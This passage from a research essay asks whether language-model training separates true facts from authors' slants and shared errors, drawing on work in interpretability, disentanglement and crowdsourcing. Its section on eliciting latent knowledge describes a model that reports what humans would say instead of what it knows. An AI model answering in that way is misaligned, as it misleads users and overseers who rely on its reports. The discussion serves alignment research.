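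So ordinary training can settle on a patchwork of heuristics even when a tiny general rule exists, as it does for addition. This counts against expecting training to find a compact representation of facts, slants and filters, which are far messier than addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) complicated this picture in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, which studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a newer version of Llama. They found that the models place each number on a kind of helix, with a straight line for size and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, a model in effect rotates one number's position on each circle by the other number's angle. When they replaced a number's activations in GPT-J with values calculated from a formula for this helix, they recovered about 86 percent of the effect of the real activations on addition.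 The formula did less well on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where a generic summary of the activations worked better.

For addition, the same models may contain something closer to a single algorithm. The two accounts could even describe the same machinery at different levels, because a neuron that reads a position off a helix would be expected to respond, roughly, to answers in a certain range or with a certain remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark model some individual neurons this way.

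The narrow rules also depend less on wording than "shallow" suggests. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A compact core of the same neurons carried out the calculations in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. This is partly unsurprising, since activations from a successful run may already contain the answer. But a model that had learned only how sums usually look in print would be unlikely to use the same neurons for word problems.

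What a network learns also depends on its training data and how the text is split into tokens. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) attributes the patchwork to training data that never required large models to carry systematically, and reports that a small model trained on multiplication in a suitable format builds an explicit representation of the carry. Work reviewed in *Close enough?* (2026) traces errors in ten-digit additions to noise in an internal carry signal, which makes a digit one too high or too low. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that tokenization determines whether the periodic structure appears in models trained on addition from scratch. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and they note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

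The same could hold for biased documents. If each sponsor in a corpus writes about its own drug in its own journal, separating the drug, the sponsor and the journal would do little to improve a network's predictions.

### When a slant is worth learning

In the 50-author example, a shared table of facts with a list of exceptions achieved about 72 percent of the possible saving, and a heuristic can do the same. The rule "give the most common answer to this question" needs only a count of past answers. It is wrong about 5 percent of the time, so the loss is about 0.29 bits per report instead of 1.

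The rest of the saving came from the slants, and it depended on each author having written 1,000 reports. Now suppose an author has written only 20. With a 5 percent error rate, listing the exceptions takes 20 × 0.286, or about 5.7 bits. Stating the author's two pet topics still takes 7.6 bits, so the slant does not pay. The two costs are equal at 7.6 ÷ 0.286, or near 26 reports. (A cleverer list, which allows for a false "yes" but never a false "no", moves that point up to about 32.)

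Storing a fact in a table saves bits much sooner. Two reports of the same fact take 2 bits without the table and about 1.6 with it, of which one bit records the fact and the rest allows for errors.

Spreading the same 50,000 reports over more authors therefore affects the world and the authors very differently:

| Description | 50 authors, 1,000 reports each | 2,500 authors, 20 reports each |
|---|---|---|
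| Separate answers | 50,000 bits | 50,000 bits |
| Shared facts with exceptions | 15,100 | 15,300 |
| Shared facts with individual slants | 1,380 | 19,900 |
| Shared facts with five common slants | 1,150 | 6,840 |

With 2,500 occasional authors, the fact table shortens the total description by as much as before, but describing each author's slant lengthens it. On these numbers, a network might well learn the facts and treat the authors' errors as noise.

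The main reply, shown in the last row of the table, is that authors share slants. With five camps, assigning an author to one takes only 2.3 bits. Twenty reports are then plenty, and with enough authors in each camp the break-even point drops to about 8. Authors in Andreas's toy encyclopedia shared slants in this way. Real parties, professions and companies presumably work the same way, though a model still needs the full number of bits for an eccentric who belongs to no camp. Large corpora also contain many documents by the same newspaper or drug company, which puts those authors far past 26 reports.

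A predictor also doesn't have to specify a slant in full before using it. An ideal learner that starts with all 190 pairs of topics open and narrows them down needs about 3.6 bits on average over 20 reports. That is less than either list of exceptions needs, so this learner has no minimum number of reports. It does have to learn first that authors have pet topics, but it can learn that from the whole corpus. This doesn't show that gradient descent produces anything like this learner, and the arithmetic results are a reason for caution.

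A model often has little reason to learn a journal's publication rule, because shifting the probabilities of a few words predicts the documents just as well, as with the list of 400. The space needed to state the rule is never the obstacle here, because the rule affects thousands of documents.

### The strong and the moderate version

The claim that shallow heuristics are enough has a strong and a moderate version. Bender and colleagues hold the strong version, that language models contain only rules about wording and no model of the world. In the moderate version, networks model something where enough text depends on it to make modelling it worthwhile, and use simple rules elsewhere.

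Hubinger and colleagues list "a loose collection of heuristics" among the things a language model might be, and consider some forms of the idea still plausible. But they point out that any such account has to allow for mechanisms as complex as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They rule the idea out only for models that match people across many cognitive tasks, because predicting humans should take some degree of optimisation. This is an expectation about capable models rather than a finding, and a collection with enough good heuristics might meet it.

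If the strong version is right, a probe for whether a drug works can succeed only by picking up the wording of the documents it was trained on, so it should fail when the same result appears in a registry table or a patient's letter. If the moderate version is right, the probe should still work in those formats for drugs that thousands of documents discuss, but do badly for drugs that only two or three discuss. A party's slant should likewise be easier to find in the activations than an occasional writer's. The finding that the same neurons handle sums in symbols, stories and code counts against the strong version, at least for arithmetic.

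However, a successful probe on familiar material is only weak evidence against shallow heuristics. In Nikankin and colleagues' main model, a linear probe could read the correct answer from the middle layers onwards, even though the network had reached it through dozens of narrow rules. Researchers have found similar collections of rules in networks trained on Othello and on planetary orbits. Networks that can use a stored fact in one task but not in another would be further evidence of such rules. A better test than probing is whether one intervention has the right effect across many different inputs.

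The positions differ more sharply in their predictions for unfamiliar inputs. On the strong version, a model given a new combination of author and fact can use only word statistics, so it should give the most common answer. The moderate version predicts that the model will do well when the new case falls within a well-built patch and poorly when it falls just outside.

A test could use the 50-author corpus, whose authors fall into five camps. A new author gives one false "yes", then several accurate answers on other topics, ending with a "no". The next question is about another false item in the first topic. The consensus rule and the rule of repeating the last answer both predict "no". A network that has learned the camps predicts "yes" if one of them favours that topic, but may treat the earlier answer as a stray error if none does. Only a network that has learned slant as a general rule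 for any topic predicts "yes" in both cases.

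## The case that compression cannot tell truth from shared error

A network that passed this test would have learned that authors depart from a common table of answers in regular ways, but the table itself could still contain mistakes. People who hold the third position start from this possibility. They accept that hidden structure improves prediction and that training may find some of it, but they deny that the prediction loss makes it divide into the truth, the authors and the publication filter. As Krestnikov puts it, "models compress text, not reality".

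### Different causes, identical documents

Suppose each document gives a thermometer reading equal to the true temperature plus that thermometer's bias. Raising every temperature in the model by one degree and lowering every bias by one degree leaves the readings unchanged. The two versions of the model differ about the world and the instruments but give every document the same probability, so their prediction loss is the same and training does not favor either. The temperatures are therefore not identifiable, and more readings from the same thermometers won't change that.

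Differences in bias between sources are easier to detect. If two thermometers hang in the same room and one reads a degree higher, their biases differ by a degree whatever the true temperature is. But comparing sources can't reveal an error they all share, which is why researchers needed the FDA's records to show how much the published antidepressant trials exaggerated the drugs' effects.

Some ambiguities are harmless. A model could store all 1,000 facts of the 50-author example reversed, and reverse them again whenever it predicts a report. That adds a few bits, and anyone who knew the convention could still recover the truth. The thermometer ambiguity is more serious because the two versions give water different boiling points.

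### Thirty errors that every author shares

Suppose all 50 authors are mistaken about the same 30 facts and apply their slants on top of those mistakes. One model takes the mistakes as facts. Its facts and slants take about 1,380 bits, as before. Another model stores the true answers together with a list of the 30 that everybody gets wrong. The list takes

log₂ (1,000 choose 30) ≈ 191 bits

which brings the total to about 1,570. Both models predict every report perfectly, so the false table gives the shorter description by 191 bits, or more than 6 bits for each false answer.

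No learner could work out the longer description from the reports. There are about 2¹⁹¹ ways to choose 30 facts out of 1,000, and each implies a different "true" table that fits the corpus equally well. The prequential code doesn't help, because new reports repeat the shared error.

Dissenting authors add the true answers to the description, but nothing marks those answers as true. Suppose one author, Jones, has all 30 facts right. A description must now contain both versions of those answers. It can use the false table and list the 30 facts on which Jones departs from it, or use the true table and list the 30 facts on which everyone else departs from it. Either way, the list takes 191 bits and naming Jones takes about 6, so the two descriptions are equally long. The same holds for 10 or 40 dissenters, provided they agree with one another.

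The earlier penalty of 450 bits for a wrong entry also overstates how strongly compression favors the true table, because it counted a separate exception for each accurate author. Stating one exception for the whole group takes only about 10 bits. The true table still gives a shorter description, but only slightly, because the slants already account for the authors who disagree.

### Why the data alone cannot separate the factors

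Image researchers ran into the same problem. Many hoped that a network trained on unlabelled pictures would keep each cause of a picture, such as an object's shape or position, in its own part of the representation. This property, called disentanglement, is close to what a factored representation provides. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement without further assumptions.

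In a simple example, a learner sees only reports produced by two factors, a drug's strength and a sponsor's slant. If these factors vary independently along the same bell curve, centered at zero, then so do their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Strength and slant can be worked out from these two new factors, so a model could draw the new factors at random, convert them back and generate the same reports with the same probabilities.

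But a change in strength alone changes both new factors. The learner receives the same reports whichever pair produced them, so it learns the same representation, which cannot separate the factors in both pairs. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such scramblings exist for any set of independent factors with a probability density, whether or not it is bell-shaped.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to pick out the well-separated models without knowing the true factors. They did not find that separated representations let a learner learn later tasks from fewer examples. This is some evidence against one claimed benefit of factoring, though it comes only from image models.

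The theorem carries over to biased documents only in part, because yes/no facts can't be mixed as freely as variables that follow a bell curve. If exactly half of all drugs work, whatever the sponsor, a model can replace "does the drug work?" with "does the drug work or is the sponsor slanted, but not both?", because the answer to the new question is also "yes" half the time whatever the sponsor. If 30 percent of drugs work, how often the new answer is "yes" depends on the sponsor, so the substitution fails.

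A corpus also has a structure that the theorem leaves out. In the theorem's setting, each picture comes with its own fresh factors, whereas in a corpus the same drug appears in documents by several sponsors and the same sponsor writes about several drugs. A model can store a drug's strength once and reuse it, but it can't reuse the sum of strength and slant, which changes with every sponsor. Locatello and colleagues mention other work that exploits known relations between samples, and they claim only that separation takes assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is impossible in practice. So the theorem refutes the idea that low loss alone separates the causes, but not the argument from description length. That argument adds a preference for short descriptions, and a scrambled model has to include the instructions for unscrambling.

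A result about language models looks more encouraging. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) treat text as the product of hidden concepts. Each combination of concepts has some probability given the text so far. Under certain conditions, the activations from which a successful next-token predictor computes its output are approximately a linear function of the logarithms of these probabilities.

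One of the theorem's conditions is that the text nearly determines which concepts produced it. A shared error doesn't meet this condition, because no text distinguishes the error from the truth. The list of probabilities also has one entry for every combination of concepts, so redrawing the boundaries between concepts only reorders the entries. The theorem is good support for the claim that prediction can recover hidden information, but it doesn't show whether that information separates into parts for the world, the authors and the filter.

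### Why simplicity may not pick the right split

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study whether a preference for simplicity would settle a similar question. Their observer knows all of a person's behaviour and wants to work out the person's goals. People make systematic errors, so the observer has to split the behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions with whatever biases the person has. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) gives the observed behaviour.

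For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes them fit. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme examples:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces these actions regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the reverse of what they do, and plans perfectly badly.

One would expect simplicity to rule these out. But any pair that fits also provides a program for the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each extreme pair consists of that program plus a few instructions, so all three are close to the minimum. Similarly, reversing both the reward function and the planner of a sensible account leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language.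 In a contrived one, the sensible pair could be a single symbol.)

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that a sensible account is much longer than the shortest possible one, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. They point out that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to state which part of each price is bias. Such judgements vary between cultures and even within one person, so they seem to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

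This doesn't quite establish the conjecture. If wants and planning habits really produce the behaviour, the shortest program for it may already use them, so the sensible account could be as short as any other. The same construction also applies to physics, where a theorist could replace the laws of nature with a single law that exactly this history occurs, but few people would conclude that simplicity is useless there.

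When the result is applied to documents, facts replace goals and the authors' habits replace the planner. One extreme account has no facts about the world and attributes everything in the documents to the authors' habits. It can include the whole 1,380-bit description of the 50 authors within those habits, so it is only slightly longer. But that description still contains a shared fact table and 50 slants, which is the structure the separation argument predicts. So I take this part of the result as a warning about how the parts are labelled more than about whether the structure is there.

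The reversal applies even more strongly when two camps of authors contradict each other. Swapping which camp is mistaken changes neither the reports nor the length of the description.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge one another's biases and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and do, which no amount of observation could supply. A reader of drug trials relies on a similar assumption when trusting a registry over a sponsor's article.

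### The cheaper route to an answer

Even if a model contains the true table, its answer to a question may draw on something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, is the source of the diamond thought experiment and is about training a model to report facts that the camera missed. Christiano worries about how a model gets from what it knows to an answer. It could look up what happened and put that into words, or it could use its knowledge of people to work out what a person would say. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls these "direct translation" and the "human simulator", and raises the concern that a search for any workable mapping will find the simulator.

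The simulator may take fewer bits because a good model of the world already includes a good model of people and how they talk. The simulator needs little more than a pointer to that part, whereas direct translation needs its own rules for turning events into words. In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes a trillion bits, to which the simulator would add 1,000 and direct translation 10,000.

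The simulator also fits human answers better, because it reproduces their mistakes. Suppose people answer 1 percent of yes/no questions wrongly. An honest model needs about 0.08 bits per answer to encode these errors, while a perfect simulator needs none. Even if the honest model itself took 9,000 fewer bits to describe, the simulator would give a shorter total encoding after about 111,000 answers.

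Christiano discusses models trained to answer questions and assumes that the model has learned what is true, which concedes much of the separation argument. The problem is worse for a text predictor, because it must predict what some author would write at every token but never has to use its world model to give an honest answer. A probe trained on human labels could fail in the same way, by detecting what people would say rather than what is true.

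The problem is hard to fix by adjusting the training. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding answers that are harder to predict, in the hope that a simulator's answers would be too uniform. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and describe some possible world that fits the observations. Christiano has sketched a method in which direct translation would make up for the complexity it adds, because rules for using words correctly also narrow down how the people in the world model can speak. He expects that step, at best, to remove the simulator's advantage.

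### Facts that constrain one another

The main reply to the calculation with 30 errors is that real facts are not 1,000 separate coin tosses. A drug that does nothing can't also shorten hospital stays. Suppose 400 laws connect the facts, each of the form "an even number of these answers are yes", so that 600 answers determine the rest. The true table then takes 600 bits, and the list of shared errors still takes 191. A model that takes the errors as facts needs no such list, but it has to state which laws its table breaks. Leaving out the slants and the laws themselves, which take the same number of bits in both cases, the totals are:

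| Laws broken by each false answer | Errors taken as facts | Truth plus a list of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 bits | 791 bits |
| One | 750 | 791 |
| Two | 840 | 791 |
| Three | 903 | 791 |

The figures assume that no two false answers break the same law. One broken law per error isn't enough to expose the false table, but two are. This gives little protection against errors about isolated facts, such as the date of a minor meeting, but a lot against a false claim in the middle of a well-developed science. The top row is the difficult case, because a model needs fewer bits to accept errors that break no laws than to correct them. Krestnikov's models, for instance, showed no preference at any size for the truth over the coherent false rules in his main corpora.

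Some researchers have tried to use consistency to find truth inside a trained model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) is based on the claim that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a model are likely to share. Its method searches for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its opposite probabilities adding up to 1. A further term in the objective favours confident answers.

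Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features also satisfy this structure. One such feature is whether a sponsor would assert a statement, since a sponsor who affirms a statement will deny its opposite. In some of their experiments, such methods found another prominent feature instead of knowledge. This is a strong objection to using negation as the test, because a false table can satisfy the negation rule as easily as a true one. The objection is weaker against tests that use laws connecting many different facts.

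Sources with different interests and instruments can help a model tell truth from shared error. If a drug doesn't work, the failure affects competitors' trials, hospital records and patients' letters as well as the sponsor's articles. A model that relied on the sponsors' version would need exceptions for each kind of record, or a second set of facts about which drugs work that fits all of them. That second set would in effect be the truth, and the model would have good reason to use it widely. This works only if the records don't copy the articles and the publication filter lets them into the corpus.

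### Estimating truth and error together

Statisticians have long had methods for cases where nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave an algorithm for estimating how often observers make mistakes in patients' records when the patient's true response is unavailable. It alternates between estimating the true responses from the observers' answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and re-estimating each observer's error rates from those responses.

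The method assumes that observers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, an assumption that *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states explicitly. To see what this assumption provides, suppose there are three observers, each as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. Each observer's score is twice their accuracy minus 1, so someone who is always right scores 1 and someone who tosses a coin scores 0. If the errors are independent, twice a pair's rate of agreement, minus 1, equals the product of their scores.

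Suppose observers 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of cases, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The products of their scores are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of observer 1's score is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so the score is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90 percent. The accuracies of observers 2 and 3 come out at 80 and 70 percent, although nobody has checked any answers. But a score of −0.8 for observer 1 fits just as well, and would make the three accuracies 10, 20 and 30 percent. Excluding that solution requires assuming that observers are right more often than not.

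The method fails when observers share errors. Suppose all three observers are right 70 percent of the time, but observer 2 copies observer 1. Observers 1 and 2 then agree on every case, and each agrees with observer 3 on 58 percent of cases. The same arithmetic now gives observers 1 and 2 an estimated accuracy of 100 percent and observer 3 only 58 percent, because it counts agreement produced by copying as evidence of accuracy.

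*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that in 1979 nobody knew under what conditions the model was identifiable. Later work proved that it is identifiable in special cases and, using agreement among three observers at a time, for questions with more than two possible answers. It remains unclear when extensions that allow some questions to be harder, or observers to differ in ability, are identifiable.

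Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they assess diagnostic tests without a definitive one to compare them with. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that estimates of the tests' accuracy depend on how one assumes the tests' errors are related, and that the data can hardly ever show which assumption is right. They also found that definitive results for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to that assumption. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independent errors biases the results but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

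The best answer to the third position is probably that truth and error can be separated when enough sources err independently, or when a few reliable records settle some of the cases, as the FDA's registry did for antidepressants. A large corpus may well contain such records on many subjects, but a text predictor would have to discover which records are reliable, and nothing guarantees that it will.

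### Where the three positions part

The positions lead to different expectations about trained networks on several points:

- Whether a network stores a fact once and uses it to predict many authors. The separation argument predicts this, and people who doubt that compression finds truth can accept it. The heuristics view allows it only for widely discussed facts, if at all.
- Whether an intervention can change the author and leave the facts alone. The separation argument requires it. On the third position it may or may not be possible, since a network with mixed factors could predict equally well.
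- Which answer a network prefers when two groups of sources contradict each other and each group is consistent. Simple heuristics favour the more common answer. The third position implies no preference for the truth when both are equally common and equally simple, while the separation argument needs the truth to gain support from other documents.
- Whether a probe for truth still works on questions that nearly everyone gets wrong. If it fails there, it may have been reading what people would say.
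- Whether what a network learns about one author's slant or one journal's filter helps it with unfamiliar facts, as in the test with a new author.

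## Whether training produces separate representations of separate causes

How a network learns to represent the author and the facts determines whether an intervention can change its estimate of the author without changing its estimate of the facts. Nobody has a complete list of the hidden causes behind ordinary text, so the clearest tests use artificial data whose causes the researchers chose.

### Five hidden processes behind each token

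Shai and colleagues ran five random processes side by side. Each process has a hidden state that changes from step to step, and at every step it emits a symbol that depends on that state. Three of the processes have three symbols each and two have four, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. The researchers gave each combination its own arbitrary number, with nothing to indicate that it stood for five symbols. They then trained a small transformer to predict the next number.

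To predict well, the network has to track what the tokens so far imply about each process's state. A factored representation would do this in 10 dimensions and a joint one in 242. Some of the 242 would vary very little, so Shai and colleagues counted how many dimensions account for 95 percent of the variance in the activations. That count should be 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one.

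The activations started out spread over about 100 dimensions and ended up in 11. They were only 120 numbers wide, too narrow for the full joint representation. Networks four times as wide gave similar results, so lack of room probably doesn't explain the factoring. Weight decay can't explain the low number of dimensions either, because training didn't use it.

A total of 11 doesn't show that each process has its own part. Linear regression recovered all five estimates from the activations, but it could have done so even if the parts overlapped. To test for separation, the researchers varied each process's symbols in turn while holding the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions along which the activations moved. The five counts added up to 14, while the pooled movements occupied 12 dimensions. These figures would be equal if the parts were fully separate, and the pooled figure would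 be much smaller if the parts shared most of their directions. The five parts were therefore nearly orthogonal.

The separation was already visible in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the network combines it with its context. The embeddings had about 12 significant dimensions, two for each set of three symbols and three for each set of four.

In a second data set, the processes formed a chain, and each one's behavior depended on the symbols from those before it. The network again settled on 10 dimensions, so causes can influence one another and still be represented separately. Recurrent networks showed a weaker version of the pattern. One with activations 32 numbers wide needed about 10 dimensions, but one with activations 64 numbers wide needed about 16.

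This is good evidence that predicting the next token can lead a network to separate hidden causes that nobody labelled. But the evidence concerns the geometry of the network's representations. Shai and colleagues did not overwrite one part and check that the predictions about the other four processes stayed the same, although Ehrlich and colleagues did something similar with their two automata. The five processes were also unusually easy to tell apart, because each token fixes the symbol of every process. Tokens rarely give this much information about every cause in human records, such as drug reports or the chess games in which researchers have probed for the board and the players' skill.

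### When one word is evidence about two causes

Factoring is lossless only while the causes stay independent given the text, and a short calculation shows when they do. Suppose a reader starts with independent estimates of the world W and the author A, and then reads a token x. The reader multiplies the probability of each combination of W and A by the probability that this combination would produce x. If that second probability splits into one factor for the world and one for the author, f(W) × g(A), the result is

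P(W, A | x) ∝ [P(W) × f(W)] × [P(A) × g(A)]

The reader can then update each estimate separately. If the probability of x doesn't split this way, the two estimates are correlated after the token, and a factored code loses that correlation.

A single claim by a possibly unreliable author violates this condition, as the glowing drug report did. Suppose a fact is true with probability 0.5 and the author reporting on it is reliable with probability 0.8. Reliable authors report the truth, unreliable ones always say "yes", and this author says "yes".

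| Fact and author | Before the report | Chance of "yes" | After "yes" | Product of separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, reliable | 0.40 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| True, unreliable | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| False, reliable | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| False, unreliable | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The fact is now true with probability 0.83 and the author is reliable with probability 0.67. The probability of both is also 0.67, because a reliable author who says "yes" must be right. Multiplying the two probabilities gives only 0.56 and leaves 0.11 for a reliable author making a false claim, which is impossible.

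No choice of f and g can fix this. For a false fact and a reliable author to have zero chance of producing "yes", either f(false) or g(reliable) would have to be zero, which would also rule out one of the combinations that do produce "yes". A "no" doesn't cause this problem, because only a reliable author writing about a false fact would say it, so it settles both questions.

The lost correlation matters when more evidence arrives. Suppose a registry shows that the fact is false. A reader who kept the correlation concludes that the author is unreliable and is certain the next answer will be "yes". A reader who kept only the separate estimates still thinks the author is reliable with probability 0.67, so they expect a "yes" on a new fact with probability only 0.67. This adds about 0.6 bits to the loss on the next answer. Averaged over everything that might follow the first "yes", ignoring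 the correlation at that point adds at most 0.32 bits, the mutual information between the fact's truth and the author's reliability.

### What this implies for documents

A network can use a representation between a fully factored one and a fully joint one. If one author makes claims about ten uncertain facts, separate estimates of the author's reliability and of each fact take 11 numbers, while a joint representation takes 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047. But the ten facts are independent of each other given the author's type, so the network could store one number for the author and two for each fact: its probability if the author is reliable and its probability if not. These 21 numbers specify the joint distribution exactly.

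Under this middle option, changing the network's estimate of an author's reliability should also change its estimate of some facts. If a researcher edits the activations so that the network treats the author as unreliable, the estimate for a fact that rests only on this author's "yes" should fall from 0.83 to 0.5. A change in both estimates therefore doesn't prove that the network has failed to represent the author and the fact separately.

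The difficulty disappears when the fact is already settled. A reader who is certain that a drug doesn't work learns only about the author from a glowing report, so factoring loses nothing. A network's weights can store facts that recur across many documents, so it should separate authors from well-established facts more cleanly than from claims that appear only in the current document. This prediction follows from the calculation, but these experiments didn't test it. It suggests that researchers looking for separation should start with facts the network can already recall.

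### Factoring first and correcting later

Shai and colleagues also tested data that no factored representation can predict perfectly. They replaced some of the tokens with random ones, without marking which. Only the genuine tokens carry information, and each is informative about all five processes, so the probability that a token is random affects all five estimates. The estimates therefore become correlated, as they do after the unreliable author's "yes".

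The experiments used noise levels from zero to 50 percent. At every level, the network's representation shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 percent noise, it stayed close to the representation the network would have learned without noise. With 10 percent or more, it gradually gained dimensions as further training reduced the loss. Even at 50 percent, the final representation resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one.

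Transformers seem to learn factored representations even when these make their predictions worse, at least early in training. This supports the separation argument at its weakest point, because the prediction loss alone does not favour a factored representation. A network trained on biased documents might likewise begin by estimating facts and authors separately, and learn the links between them only where enough text depends on those links.

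Random noise is a mild version of the problem, though, because it affects all five processes alike, whereas a slanted author's "yes" links one particular fact to one particular author. The hidden states also start afresh with each sequence, so the network has to infer them from context, as it would with an unfamiliar author. The experiments don't show how a network stores facts that recur across its training data.

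### The same facts in two languages

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test of that question. Blum and colleagues wanted to understand why language models can answer a question in one language and fail in another. They trained transformers with about two million parameters on the birth and death years and cities of invented people. They expressed these facts in two artificial languages, each a set of sentence templates made of random words. The languages shared only names, cities and years.

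Depending on the run, between 0 and 30 percent of the facts appeared in both languages. Each of the others appeared in only one, and the researchers later asked for it in the other. When they asked in the original language, accuracy was above 99 percent, even with a template that the network had not seen with that fact. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

The difference depended on how the networks stored the facts. Blum and colleagues computed a unification score from the activations just before the answer. The score is the average similarity between a fact's representations in the two languages, divided by the average similarity between its representations within one language. Across training runs, it correlated with cross-language accuracy at 0.97. A version based on gradients, which compares how the examples would change the weights, correlated at 0.94. The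 networks that failed went through an early phase in which they represented sentences in the same language more similarly than sentences about the same fact.

The share of facts that appear in both languages affects both the score and the accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show what causes unification. Two further experiments give better evidence about the cause. In the first, the researchers changed how informative the language was about the answer. They added facts either to make each city and year equally common in both languages or, with the same number of added facts, to increase the existing differences. Cross-language accuracy was lowest when the differences grew. Evening out the frequencies raised it, even in data where no fact appeared in both languages.

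The second experiment changed how easily the network could recognise the language. A network that reads whole words can identify the language from almost any single word, while a network that reads single characters has to combine several characters. Blum and colleagues compared two character-reading networks on the same examples, one with everything in lower case and the other with the second language's templates in capitals. Cross-language accuracy was higher when everything was in lower case, which made the language harder to recognise.

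Their explanation is that before a network has learned where anybody was born, it can lower its loss by guessing cities that are common in the current language. If the language is easy to recognise, the network learns to do this first and then stores facts separately for each language. The early advantage of simple cues, which supports the case for shallow heuristics, can therefore affect how a network stores facts long after it has learned them. Making the networks ten times larger or smaller made little difference. Ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not improve the transfer, but using more templates per language improved it substantially.

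The description-length argument doesn't strictly predict a shared store here, because a fact that appears in only one language takes up as much space in a shared table as in a separate one. The same is true of a fact that only one of the 50 authors reports. But the facts that appeared in both languages were evidence that the languages describe the same people. Many of these networks did not apply that rule to the other facts, although they could have.

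Full-sized models show some sign of the same effect. Blum and colleagues found that four open models answered more consistently between English and another language when the two shared more vocabulary, with an average correlation of 0.69. Languages that share words with English may also resemble it in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled runs.

### From languages to authors

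The analogy with biased documents is an inference, since Blum and colleagues' data contain no authors. A recognisable style would correspond to a recognisable language, and a distinct slant would mean that knowing the author helps predict what the text claims. If the analogy holds, a network is most likely to store facts separately for sources that differ sharply in both style and slant. A fact that only one of those sources reports would then barely improve predictions about the others.

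Publication filters could have the same effect. Registry entries and journal articles are formatted differently, and positive results were less common among all the registered antidepressant trials than among the published ones, so the format helps predict the result. A network might learn early in training to expect positive results in journal articles and mixed results in registry entries, and then store what it learns about each drug separately for each format.

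Authors differ from these artificial languages in ways that could favour either a common store of facts or separate ones. People who write in the same language share most of their vocabulary and report many of the same events, which should favour a common store. But authors can contradict each other, whereas the two artificial languages never do. Once a network has learned a person's birthplace, the language no longer helps to predict it, though Blum and colleagues found that the activations still encoded the language. The author's identity would still help, because a slanted author may misreport the birthplace. A network could handle this well with either a shared table and a slant for each author or a separate table for each recognisable group.

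### The same fact in different kinds of question

Large models may divide their facts in other ways too. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of OLMo 3, an open model family with publicly released intermediate snapshots. It tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model draws on a single store of facts, a fact it can recall in one format should be available in any other format it can handle.

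Elhelo and colleagues could test 1,031 cases in the 7-billion-parameter model, and in 47.9 percent of them the model did not recall the fact in the second format by the expected snapshot. The figure for the 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3 percent. They counted a model as able to handle a format once it could reliably recall a quarter of the facts that way. That threshold is low, so some of the failures may reflect trouble with the format itself. Facts that a model could already produce as an answer usually carried over to other formats better than facts it could only pick from a list.

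They then searched four other models for small sets of components whose removal would reduce accuracy on one fact in one format and leave everything else intact. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, removing such a set for a country's official language reduced accuracy in the chosen format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8 percent.

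This shows that some of the components used to recall a fact are specific to the format, but it is less clear that the fact itself is stored several times. The search favored sets of components with narrow effects, so it would tend to miss any components that the formats share. The components it found might also carry an answer from a common store into a particular format. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how many sets of components encode a given fact, and that other components may contribute.

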